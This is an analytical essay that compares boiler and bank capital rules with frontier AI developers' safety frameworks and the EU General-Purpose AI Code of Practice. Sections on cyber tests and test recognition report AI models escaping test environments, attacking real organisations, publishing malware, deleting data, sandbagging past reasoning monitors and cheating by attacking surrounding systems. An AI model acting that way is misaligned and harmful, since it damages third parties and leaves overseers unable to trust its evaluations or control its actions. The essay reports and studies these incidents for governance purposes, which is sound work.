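A good design also needs maintenance. In 2017 a pressure vessel exploded at a box factory in St. Louis and killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), lists corrosion, inspection and repair among the main issues.

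### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money from its shareholders that can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main industrial countries, agreed on minimum capital requirements in 1988. Those rules mostly covered the risk that borrowers would fail to repay. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital needed to cover another risk, that the shares, bonds or currencies a bank held might fall in price.

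The banks asked to use their own models instead, and the Basle Committee agreed. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) acknowledged that many large international banks were still gaining experience with these models. The rule therefore codified a fairly new practice, which had not been through a major crisis in the form banks were using.

The models estimated value at risk, the loss that a bank has a given probability of not exceeding over a given period. The rule set the probability at 99% and the period at ten trading days. Banks had to use at least a year of past prices, and their capital had to equal the higher of the previous day's value at risk and three times its average over the last 60 business days.

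Suppose that a bank holds $100 million of shares. Their price has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical daily movement, of 1%, or $1 million. If the movements follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, losses will stay below 2.33 standard deviations on 99% of days:

```
One-day value at risk:  2.33 × $1 million    = $2.33 million
Ten-day value at risk:  √10 × $2.33 million  = $7.37 million
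Capital:                3 × $7.37 million    = $22.1 million
```

The calculation uses the square root of ten because good and bad days partly cancel out if they are independent. If the bank's holdings and the market have been steady for 60 days, three times the average is the higher amount.

The banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee kept it, explaining that extreme price movements are more common than a normal distribution implies, that the past may be a poor guide to the future, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. All three concerns proved relevant in 2007. However, the Committee's overview included no calculation showing that 3 was enough.

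The data requirement was especially weak. A ten-day loss worse than the 99% level should occur about once in 100 ten-day periods, or once in four years of trading, but a bank could estimate that level from one year of data. If that year was calm, the risk looked small.

If the daily standard deviation in the example had been 0.5% over the past year, the required capital would be only $11.1 million. Suppose it then jumps to 2%. The bank now has a 1% chance of losing more than $14.7 million in ten days, which would wipe out this capital. After a month at 2%, a model that gives every day of the past year equal weight would still put the standard deviation at only about 0.75%.

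### The backtest

Supervisors checked the models by backtesting, or comparing a model's estimates with what happened afterwards. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) also adopted this practice from the banks, which had not settled on one method. Under the framework, a bank compares each day's profit or loss with its one-day value at risk and counts the exceptions, the days when it lost more than the estimate. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days.

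| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85, unless the bank shows that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

A year is too short to reliably distinguish good models from bad ones. By the Committee's figures, a correct model would have five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years. A model whose estimates covered only 98% of days, and so failed twice as often as it should, would stay in the green zone in 44% of years.

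The test also used one-day losses, although the capital rule concerned ten-day losses. The Committee sensibly chose the shorter period because a trading bank's holdings change a great deal in ten days. An exception counted once whether the bank lost slightly more than the estimate or ten times as much, although supervisors could consider its size when deciding how to respond.

### The crisis and the repairs

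Prices were calm in the years before 2007, so value at risk was low and banks could hold large positions with little capital. Many of these positions were securities backed by American mortgages. When house prices fell and buyers for the securities disappeared, losses repeatedly exceeded the models' estimates. David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, told the *Financial Times* in August 2007 of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, so the bank must have badly misjudged either the standard deviation or the shape of the distribution.

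Some large banks recorded far more than ten exceptions in a year. The backtest showed that their models were faulty, but only after the banks had lost money, and the penalty was at most a one-third increase in required capital.

The Swiss bank UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that it had lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007. On some top-rated securities, it had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, because past prices suggested this was enough. It treated these holdings as fully hedged, so they added nothing to its value at risk.

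The Committee had seen part of this weakness in 1996, when it noted that banks had provided little evidence that their models captured the risks of individual debt securities, such as default. It therefore required capital for those risks to be at least half of what the standard formula gave. In September 1997 the Committee modified its *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) to replace this minimum with a surcharge on models that did not adequately capture default and similar events.

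In 2009 the Committee added a second calculation, stressed value at risk. The bank applies its model to its present holdings but uses prices from a year of severe losses, such as 2008. In the example, a crisis year with a standard deviation of 2% adds $44.2 million to the $11.1 million required from the calm year. The bank now needs $55.3 million, five times as much as before. The Committee also added a charge for defaults and credit-rating downgrades.

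Even a stressed value at risk ignores how bad the worst 1% of outcomes might be. In 2016 the Committee therefore decided to replace it, for setting capital, with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Suppose that two portfolios each have 200 equally likely outcomes, so that the worst 2.5% are five outcomes:

| Portfolio | Five worst losses ($ million) | 99% value at risk | Expected shortfall |
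|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6, 7, 8, 39, 60 | 8 | 24 |

Only two of the 200 losses in each portfolio exceed $8 million, so both have the same value at risk. Expected shortfall is three times higher for B. A trader with a limit on value at risk could prefer B if it earned slightly more in ordinary times.

Expected shortfall still depends on the bank's estimate of rare losses, and it is harder to backtest because it is an average over very few days. The Basel Committee kept value at risk for backtesting, and its *MAR99 Application guidance* (2019) still includes a backtesting framework. The new rules also apply model approval to each trading desk separately, so a desk whose model fails must use the standard formula. Several large jurisdictions have repeatedly postponed the 2016 rules.

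### Why the boiler code aged better

Boilers failed often and mostly independently. Two thousand explosions in a decade gave engineers many separate cases to learn from, and insurers such as Hartford had a commercial reason to examine them. Banks, however, tend to fail together, because many of them hold similar assets and sell them at the same time, which pushes prices down for all of them. A crisis that hits 20 banks is therefore closer to one observation than to 20, and decades may pass before the next.

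Physical tests helped as well. An engineer can load a joint until it breaks and repeat the test on another joint. Supervisors cannot do this to a bank, so they rely on past prices and imagined scenarios. But physical tests also have limits. The Brockton boiler had passed a pressure test when it was new and an inspection less than three months before it exploded. Engineers knew to distrust lap joints because other lap joints had cracked.

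The people who checked boilers also had different incentives from the people who made them. A boilermaker could save money by using thinner plate, but inspectors from the state or an insurance company examined the boiler, and the insurer had to pay if it exploded. Under the 1996 rule, a bank calculated its own value at risk, and a lower figure reduced the capital it needed. Supervisors approved the models and could require changes, but they depended on the bank for much of their information, and the backtest was too imprecise to detect moderate errors.

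Traders, unlike steel, could also respond to the measure used in the rule, by moving their bank into investments whose risks its model missed. UBS's partly protected mortgage securities carried such risks, whether or not anybody intended it. A risk measure that worked while banks used it for their own information could therefore become less reliable once it determined how much capital they had to hold.

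The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Basel Committee. Credit ratings, thin capital against ordinary loans and heavy short-term borrowing also contributed to the crisis, and the 1993 formula might have missed the same mortgage risks. The Committee knew that the banks' models were immature, and it added a multiplier and a test to compensate. Its mistake was to rely on these corrections, which it could not calibrate well because the data contained almost none of the losses they were meant to cover.

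The boiler engineers had better data because so many people had already died. A regulator trying to prevent the first disaster has no such record and must rely on evidence from near misses, tests to destruction or failures in similar systems. Stressed value at risk is a step in this direction, but it still takes its worst year from historical data.

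## Frontier developers' safety frameworks as the practice to be codified

Frontier developers have published safety frameworks only since September 2023 and keep rewriting them, whereas American boiler engineers had decades of explosions to learn from before they wrote their code.

Most frameworks require a company to strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that has reached a capability threshold, and some require this before further development.

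### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In October the British government issued a paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which set out nine areas of practice for developers to consider, including capability thresholds, model testing and security against theft. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

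Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks. Four more signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of the twenty as having kept the promise. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. The commitments were voluntary, so the six faced no formal penalty.

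The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the largest developers, also published a brief on what a framework should contain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the Forum's 2025 work as an example of specific technical guidance that is easy to update.

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. This partly explains why the frameworks resemble one another. In 1993 two browser teams independently built a tag for images, which was good evidence that people needed one. Twelve similar frameworks are weaker evidence of need, because the companies had a shared example to follow and had signed the same commitments.

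### What the frameworks contain

METR compared three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. In the later version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it looked for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Prevent people from misusing a released model |
| Accountability | 12 | Oversee whether staff follow the policy |
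| Updates | 12 | Revise the policy as knowledge improves |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Stop thieves from copying the trained model |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | State which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Hold a model back if safeguards are not ready |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Test at set points, such as before release |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Stop building a model if safeguards are not ready |
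| Full elicitation | 7 | Test hard enough not to underestimate the model |

These counts show only whether a framework addresses an element, and companies address the same element in very different ways. For capability thresholds, xAI and Magic rely heavily on scores on standard tests. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words, arguing that this is more flexible while understanding of the risks is still "nascent and evolving". Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds by METR's count.

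Deployment safeguards include classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content, and limits on who may use the riskier abilities. Someone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without these safeguards, so eleven companies also promise to protect the weights.

A company's conditions for halting release often differ from its conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions for halting release but none for halting development. An unreleased model can still be stolen or cause damage during testing, and a rule about release alone doesn't cover those risks.

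Elicitation is the least common element, although the thresholds depend on it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail and conclude that it lacks the ability. An attacker who lets it try ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's record of its policy's history (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts.

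Accountability measures range from internal sign-off to outside review. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously.

The companies also disagree about which harms to cover. Their frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind also covered harmful manipulation, while Cohere focused on more ordinary harms, such as discrimination and insecure code.

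### One threshold in three frameworks

The frameworks agree most about biological risk, but their thresholds for it differ in substance. The table compares three thresholds that concern relatively unskilled or poorly resourced attackers. The Google DeepMind column uses version 3.0, which the company updated in April 2026.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
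|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they can do with it | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| How much help counts | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance | Enough to cause that additional harm |
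| Compared with | The threshold does not specify | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but not through spreading it. The model would cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating the threat. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also concerns using the weapon.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, roughly the probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. If a successful attack would kill a million people, and a model raises a group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, expected deaths rise by 100. The company must then decide whether that increase is severe. Under the other two thresholds, developers would have to decide whether doubling a tiny chance is "significant" or "meaningful" help.

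If a company compares each model with the one before, every step may look small even when the total increase is large. OpenAI avoids this by using 2021 as a fixed baseline, but that baseline becomes harder to apply as people forget what was possible without modern AI.

Companies also revise their thresholds often. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It replaced this in February 2026 with a category for novel chemical and biological weapons, then revised that category in May. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the test is now whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to build a weapon with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19. This is more precise than the 2025 wording, but applying it still requires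 judgement because nobody can safely test such an attack.

### The versions in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the latest listed in METR's *Published company policies*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, which was published in April and added another set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels. In the same month, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control over AI systems as well as the biological, chemical and cyber risks covered by its predecessor.

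OpenAI still uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Before that, it had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It now allows the release of more dangerous models if it has adequate safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that it might release one at the "critical" level if a rival had already released something similar. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do, so the change is less drastic than the labels suggest. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules.

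Anthropic made the most disputed change. It had described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it removed this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plan includes keeping its existing protections against biological misuse. Protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, which the earlier policy had required for more capable models, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

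Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work.

The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that it had bound itself. They also worry that it is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance they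 prefer the new policy, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and think it better to be honest about that. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

If a committee had codified Anthropic's framework, the leading one, in 2025, the standard would have included a pause commitment that the company abandoned within about a year. But Anthropic mainly objected to pausing alone, and a rule that applied to every frontier developer would have removed that objection. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties decide whether each company's case for safety is good enough.

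### Gradings and critiques

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or had a systematic way to look for risks it had not thought of. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%.

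Another team could reasonably choose different criteria, so the exact percentages mean little. The graders also assessed documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. Still, the gap between 35% and 52% suggests that codifying the best of current practice would improve on any single framework but leave out much of what other industries expect.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies on their safety work as a whole. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

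In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI built with current methods to be disastrous, though the institute does not necessarily share their views. They mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, instead of estimating the total risk. For example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough, yet it promised to make a compelling case that it had not missed any substantial threat.

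Collman and colleagues also object to how companies interpret test results. A model that passes a dangerous-capability test has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask or the model may have held back. The researchers want companies to publish probabilities of catastrophe, even if these are guesses, so that outsiders can criticise them.

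Anthropic's 2026 policy meets part of this demand. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The policy does not require the report to give a probability for that risk. Numerical estimates don't guarantee safety, as the banks that relied on value at risk found out. But bank supervisors could at least compare those estimates with later losses, which nobody can do with a phrase like "significantly help".

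Ziosi and colleagues took a broader approach. They reviewed the research on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the unsolved problems into three classes:

- Experts have not agreed on the science or the technique.
- AI companies' practice conflicts with established risk management.
- Experts agree on what to do, but companies do not do it properly.

Ziosi and colleagues found that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and that developers' emerging practices often fit poorly with established methods. Most organisations, for instance, do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The classification is useful for deciding what to standardise, because a standard can help where companies neglect an agreed practice but cannot settle a scientific question that researchers still dispute. Ziosi and colleagues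 do not claim that their list is complete, and they caution that an area with few listed problems may just be poorly understood.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI ran internally, used it to reach the internet, and went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution.

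Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents, affecting three organisations. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

All four incidents occurred in exercises where a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the contractor's set-up had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python packages. Fifteen systems installed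 it, and the model used passwords or keys leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. It also acknowledged that its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

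These incidents exposed a gap in the frameworks, which mostly concern the misuse or theft of models. Here the danger came from the testing itself. Companies test hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, since otherwise the results would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment.

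It has since asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. It has also asked them to write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the model has an order to follow even if the set-up is wrong.

Such rules are good candidates for an early standard because each responds to a known failure, and an inspector could check whether a tester had followed it. But they would not prevent every escape. OpenAI's environment was sealed, and its models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about.

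### Models that recognise tests

A capability threshold is useful only if a model behaves in tests much as it would elsewhere. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. Meta (2026) found evidence that recognising tests affected its Muse Spark model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or determined whether Meta would release the model.

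OpenAI examined whether a model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test. When its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, the model could underperform without detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Because the company had told the model to evade monitoring, the result shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it tends to. It still weakens any claim that a low score proves a model is safe.

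Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows how often they would do the same in a real system that they mistook for a simulation.

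One of Anthropic's monitors had a similar problem. When Anthropic ran it on the original Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real and raised no alarm.

### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework and how that framework has changed, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests in one area had not been designed to leave the safety margin its policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed tests, and stated in the new policy that its methods could not yet establish a safety margin with confidence. Both changes may have been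 sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can always change a requirement it has missed.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also becoming more subjective. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate a junior researcher's work, a capability that would have triggered further duties. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

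OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best recent evidence that a framework can change what a company does. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and stopped internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, after delaying parts of its development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the company after the 2025 revision for not having worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and OpenAI seems to have settled much of its response during those weeks.

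According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new safeguards worked well. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The previous model tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided the results were good enough for release.

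Outside checks are still few but increasing. The UK's AI Security Institute found and reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four earlier incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, who may share confidential information. It has also promised a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures, though this will not cover whether its decisions were right. A review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the new governance section was thin and that the framework still depended on internal judgement.

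Anthropic must seek outside review of a Risk Report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, asks for a review. The company says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, and that it is treating them as an experiment. There is hardly any practice to codify, so a standard for outside review would have to be largely anticipatory.

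## The European Code of Practice and the delayed harmonised standards

The European Union has tried both methods under the AI Act, which it published in July 2024. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities and other AI systems by the risks they pose (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). For the most capable models, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that drew heavily on developers' safety frameworks. It came out in July 2025, about ten weeks late. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Europe's standards bodies are writing harmonised standards largely ahead of settled practice. These standards were due in April 2025 but were still unfinished in June 2026, when the EU postponed the legal duties they were meant to support.

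### How experts drafted the Code

The Code has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security deals with severe risks. It applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

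The European Commission appointed the code's drafters. Three working groups wrote the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Their chairs were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, also led the review of open problems in AI risk management.

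Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society commented on three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025. The companies that would have to follow the Code also had their own workshops with the drafters, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its changes as mostly clarification, added detail and a better fit between a company's duties and its risks. It cautions that an unchanged passage may be one the drafters had not reached yet. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final text has 10.

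The list of dangers also changed. The first draft would have made every provider assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. By the third, this was only something to consider, and the final chapter names four risks that providers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Most of the frameworks leave out discrimination, so dropping it brought the list closer to them. But the drafters kept manipulation, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks left out.

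### Which measures had precedents

In April 2025 Stelling, Yang and colleagues published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, which compared the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. They looked for passages relevant to each measure, and for most measures they found passages from at least five companies.

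This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of their subjects, but weaker evidence that companies already did what the draft asked, because a passage can be relevant to a measure and still fall well short of it. The study, like the grading of the twelve frameworks, covered only what companies had written down. Stelling and colleagues said they were not judging legal compliance or whether the measures were wise, and the draft they worked from later changed.

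The Future of Life Institute later compared the final Code with five companies' frameworks. The table draws on the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and its companion, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

| What the Code asks for | What the five frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Working out how a model could cause harm | All five did this in some form, xAI only for biological and chemical weapons |
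| An independent body to oversee risk management | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind named one or more bodies; Meta was unclear; xAI named none |
| Looking for risks that nobody has listed yet | Google DeepMind and Meta committed to it; the others had no specific process |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | Anthropic and OpenAI had internal channels; xAI mentioned reports to government agencies; Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned nothing |
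| Audit of how the company manages risk | Anthropic and OpenAI mainly covered security; Google DeepMind gave auditing as an example; Meta and xAI mentioned nothing |

The companies had the most in common on technical work and the least on checking themselves. The institute also looked for frameworks from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and found none.

### A measure taken from practice

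Measure 4.1 adapts the capability thresholds most frameworks already had. For each of the four named risks, a company must define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code leaves the company to decide where each tier begins. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows how a company might do this. In one version, a model reaches a cyber tier when it succeeds half of the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. This threshold is much easier to check than a phrase like "significantly help". But METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this tier, and that the safeguards in its example may not be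 sufficient.

The measure also requires a safety margin, to allow for weak testing and for improvements after the test. If a company gives a model 40 of these eight-hour challenges, METR's tier begins at 20 solved. To leave a margin, the company might act at 16, so a model that solved 17 would trigger the stronger safeguards. Deciding whether to act at 16 or at 12 is the hard part. Anthropic's trouble with safety margins suggests that even this measure went somewhat beyond what the companies knew how to do.

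Measure 4.2 allows a company to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Anthropic has since dropped a similar commitment of its own but, as a signatory of the Code, is still subject to the European version. Codifying the practice therefore preserved a rule after one of the companies that inspired it had changed its mind. However, each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, which weakens the rule.

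### A measure that went beyond practice

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk within the company into four jobs: managing the risk, monitoring how it is managed, overseeing both, and giving the board independent assurance that the system works. A company is presumed to comply if it follows an arrangement the measure describes, in which the executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities". Under that arrangement, a head of research could not also monitor whether the company's models are safe.

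Few developers had anything so complete. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did some of the monitoring, but none of the five frameworks described an audit function for all of risk management. The drafters were still codifying existing practice, but it came mostly from outside AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the measures on responsibility reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

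The drafters borrowed a tested structure from other industries, but they had to fit it to companies that were organised differently. The Commission's report, published 15 months after the Code, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needed clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist. The borrowed structure also doesn't guarantee safety. Many banks had separate risk departments before 2008 and still relied on models that did not show the danger.

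The drafters were more cautious about outside testing, where there was little experience to borrow. An appendix requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a new model. A company may skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It may also go ahead without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then account for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is a sensible way to write a rule ahead of practice, since it creates demand for evaluators without stopping every release until enough exist. But a company that does not want outside testers could search half-heartedly, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, would have to notice.

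### "State of the art" and updates

The drafters knew that methods would change, so they often required methods of a certain quality instead of naming specific ones. The chapter's glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods for testing and risk modelling, and their frameworks must also be state of the art.

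Suppose every developer lets a model attempt each dangerous task ten times, and researchers then publish a method that reveals abilities the ten attempts miss. Ten attempts may remain best practice for a while because the developers all accept it. But the state of the art has changed, so the developers' duty changes too, even though nobody has amended the Code. A standard that recorded only common practice would have let the developers decide among themselves when to improve their tests.

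The disadvantage is that companies and the AI Office can disagree about whether a new method is at the forefront or merely new, and a company may not learn the answer until after it has released a model. The Code reduces this uncertainty slightly by letting a company use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk, and by encouraging alternatives that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

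The Code's security rules take a different approach, pairing each aim with a measure. For example, a company should prevent people from stealing a model in transit by encrypting it with at least 256-bit security, but it may use another method that achieves the same aim. This gives smaller companies clear instructions and leaves room for better methods, much as some boiler laws allowed special designs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) observes that Google DeepMind's framework instead named levels of security without specifying the measures, because the company expected these to change.

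Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate, for example after a serious incident. They generally have to update the report on their most capable models every six months. The chairs recommended reviewing the Code itself regularly, perhaps every two years, and making emergency changes only in very rare cases. That is quick for a standard but slow for this industry, in which Anthropic's framework went from version 2.2 to 3.4 in about 14 months.

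### Who signed, and what enforcement has involved

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Several signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not frontier developers, so the safety chapter may never apply to them. METR had found no published framework from Mistral, but the Code would require the company to write one for any model with systemic risk and show it to the AI Office.

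Meta refused to sign the Code. It must still obey the Act but has to show by other means that it complies, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. The Commission warns that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. It also suggests that they compare their own measures with those in the Code, so the Code may still become their benchmark.

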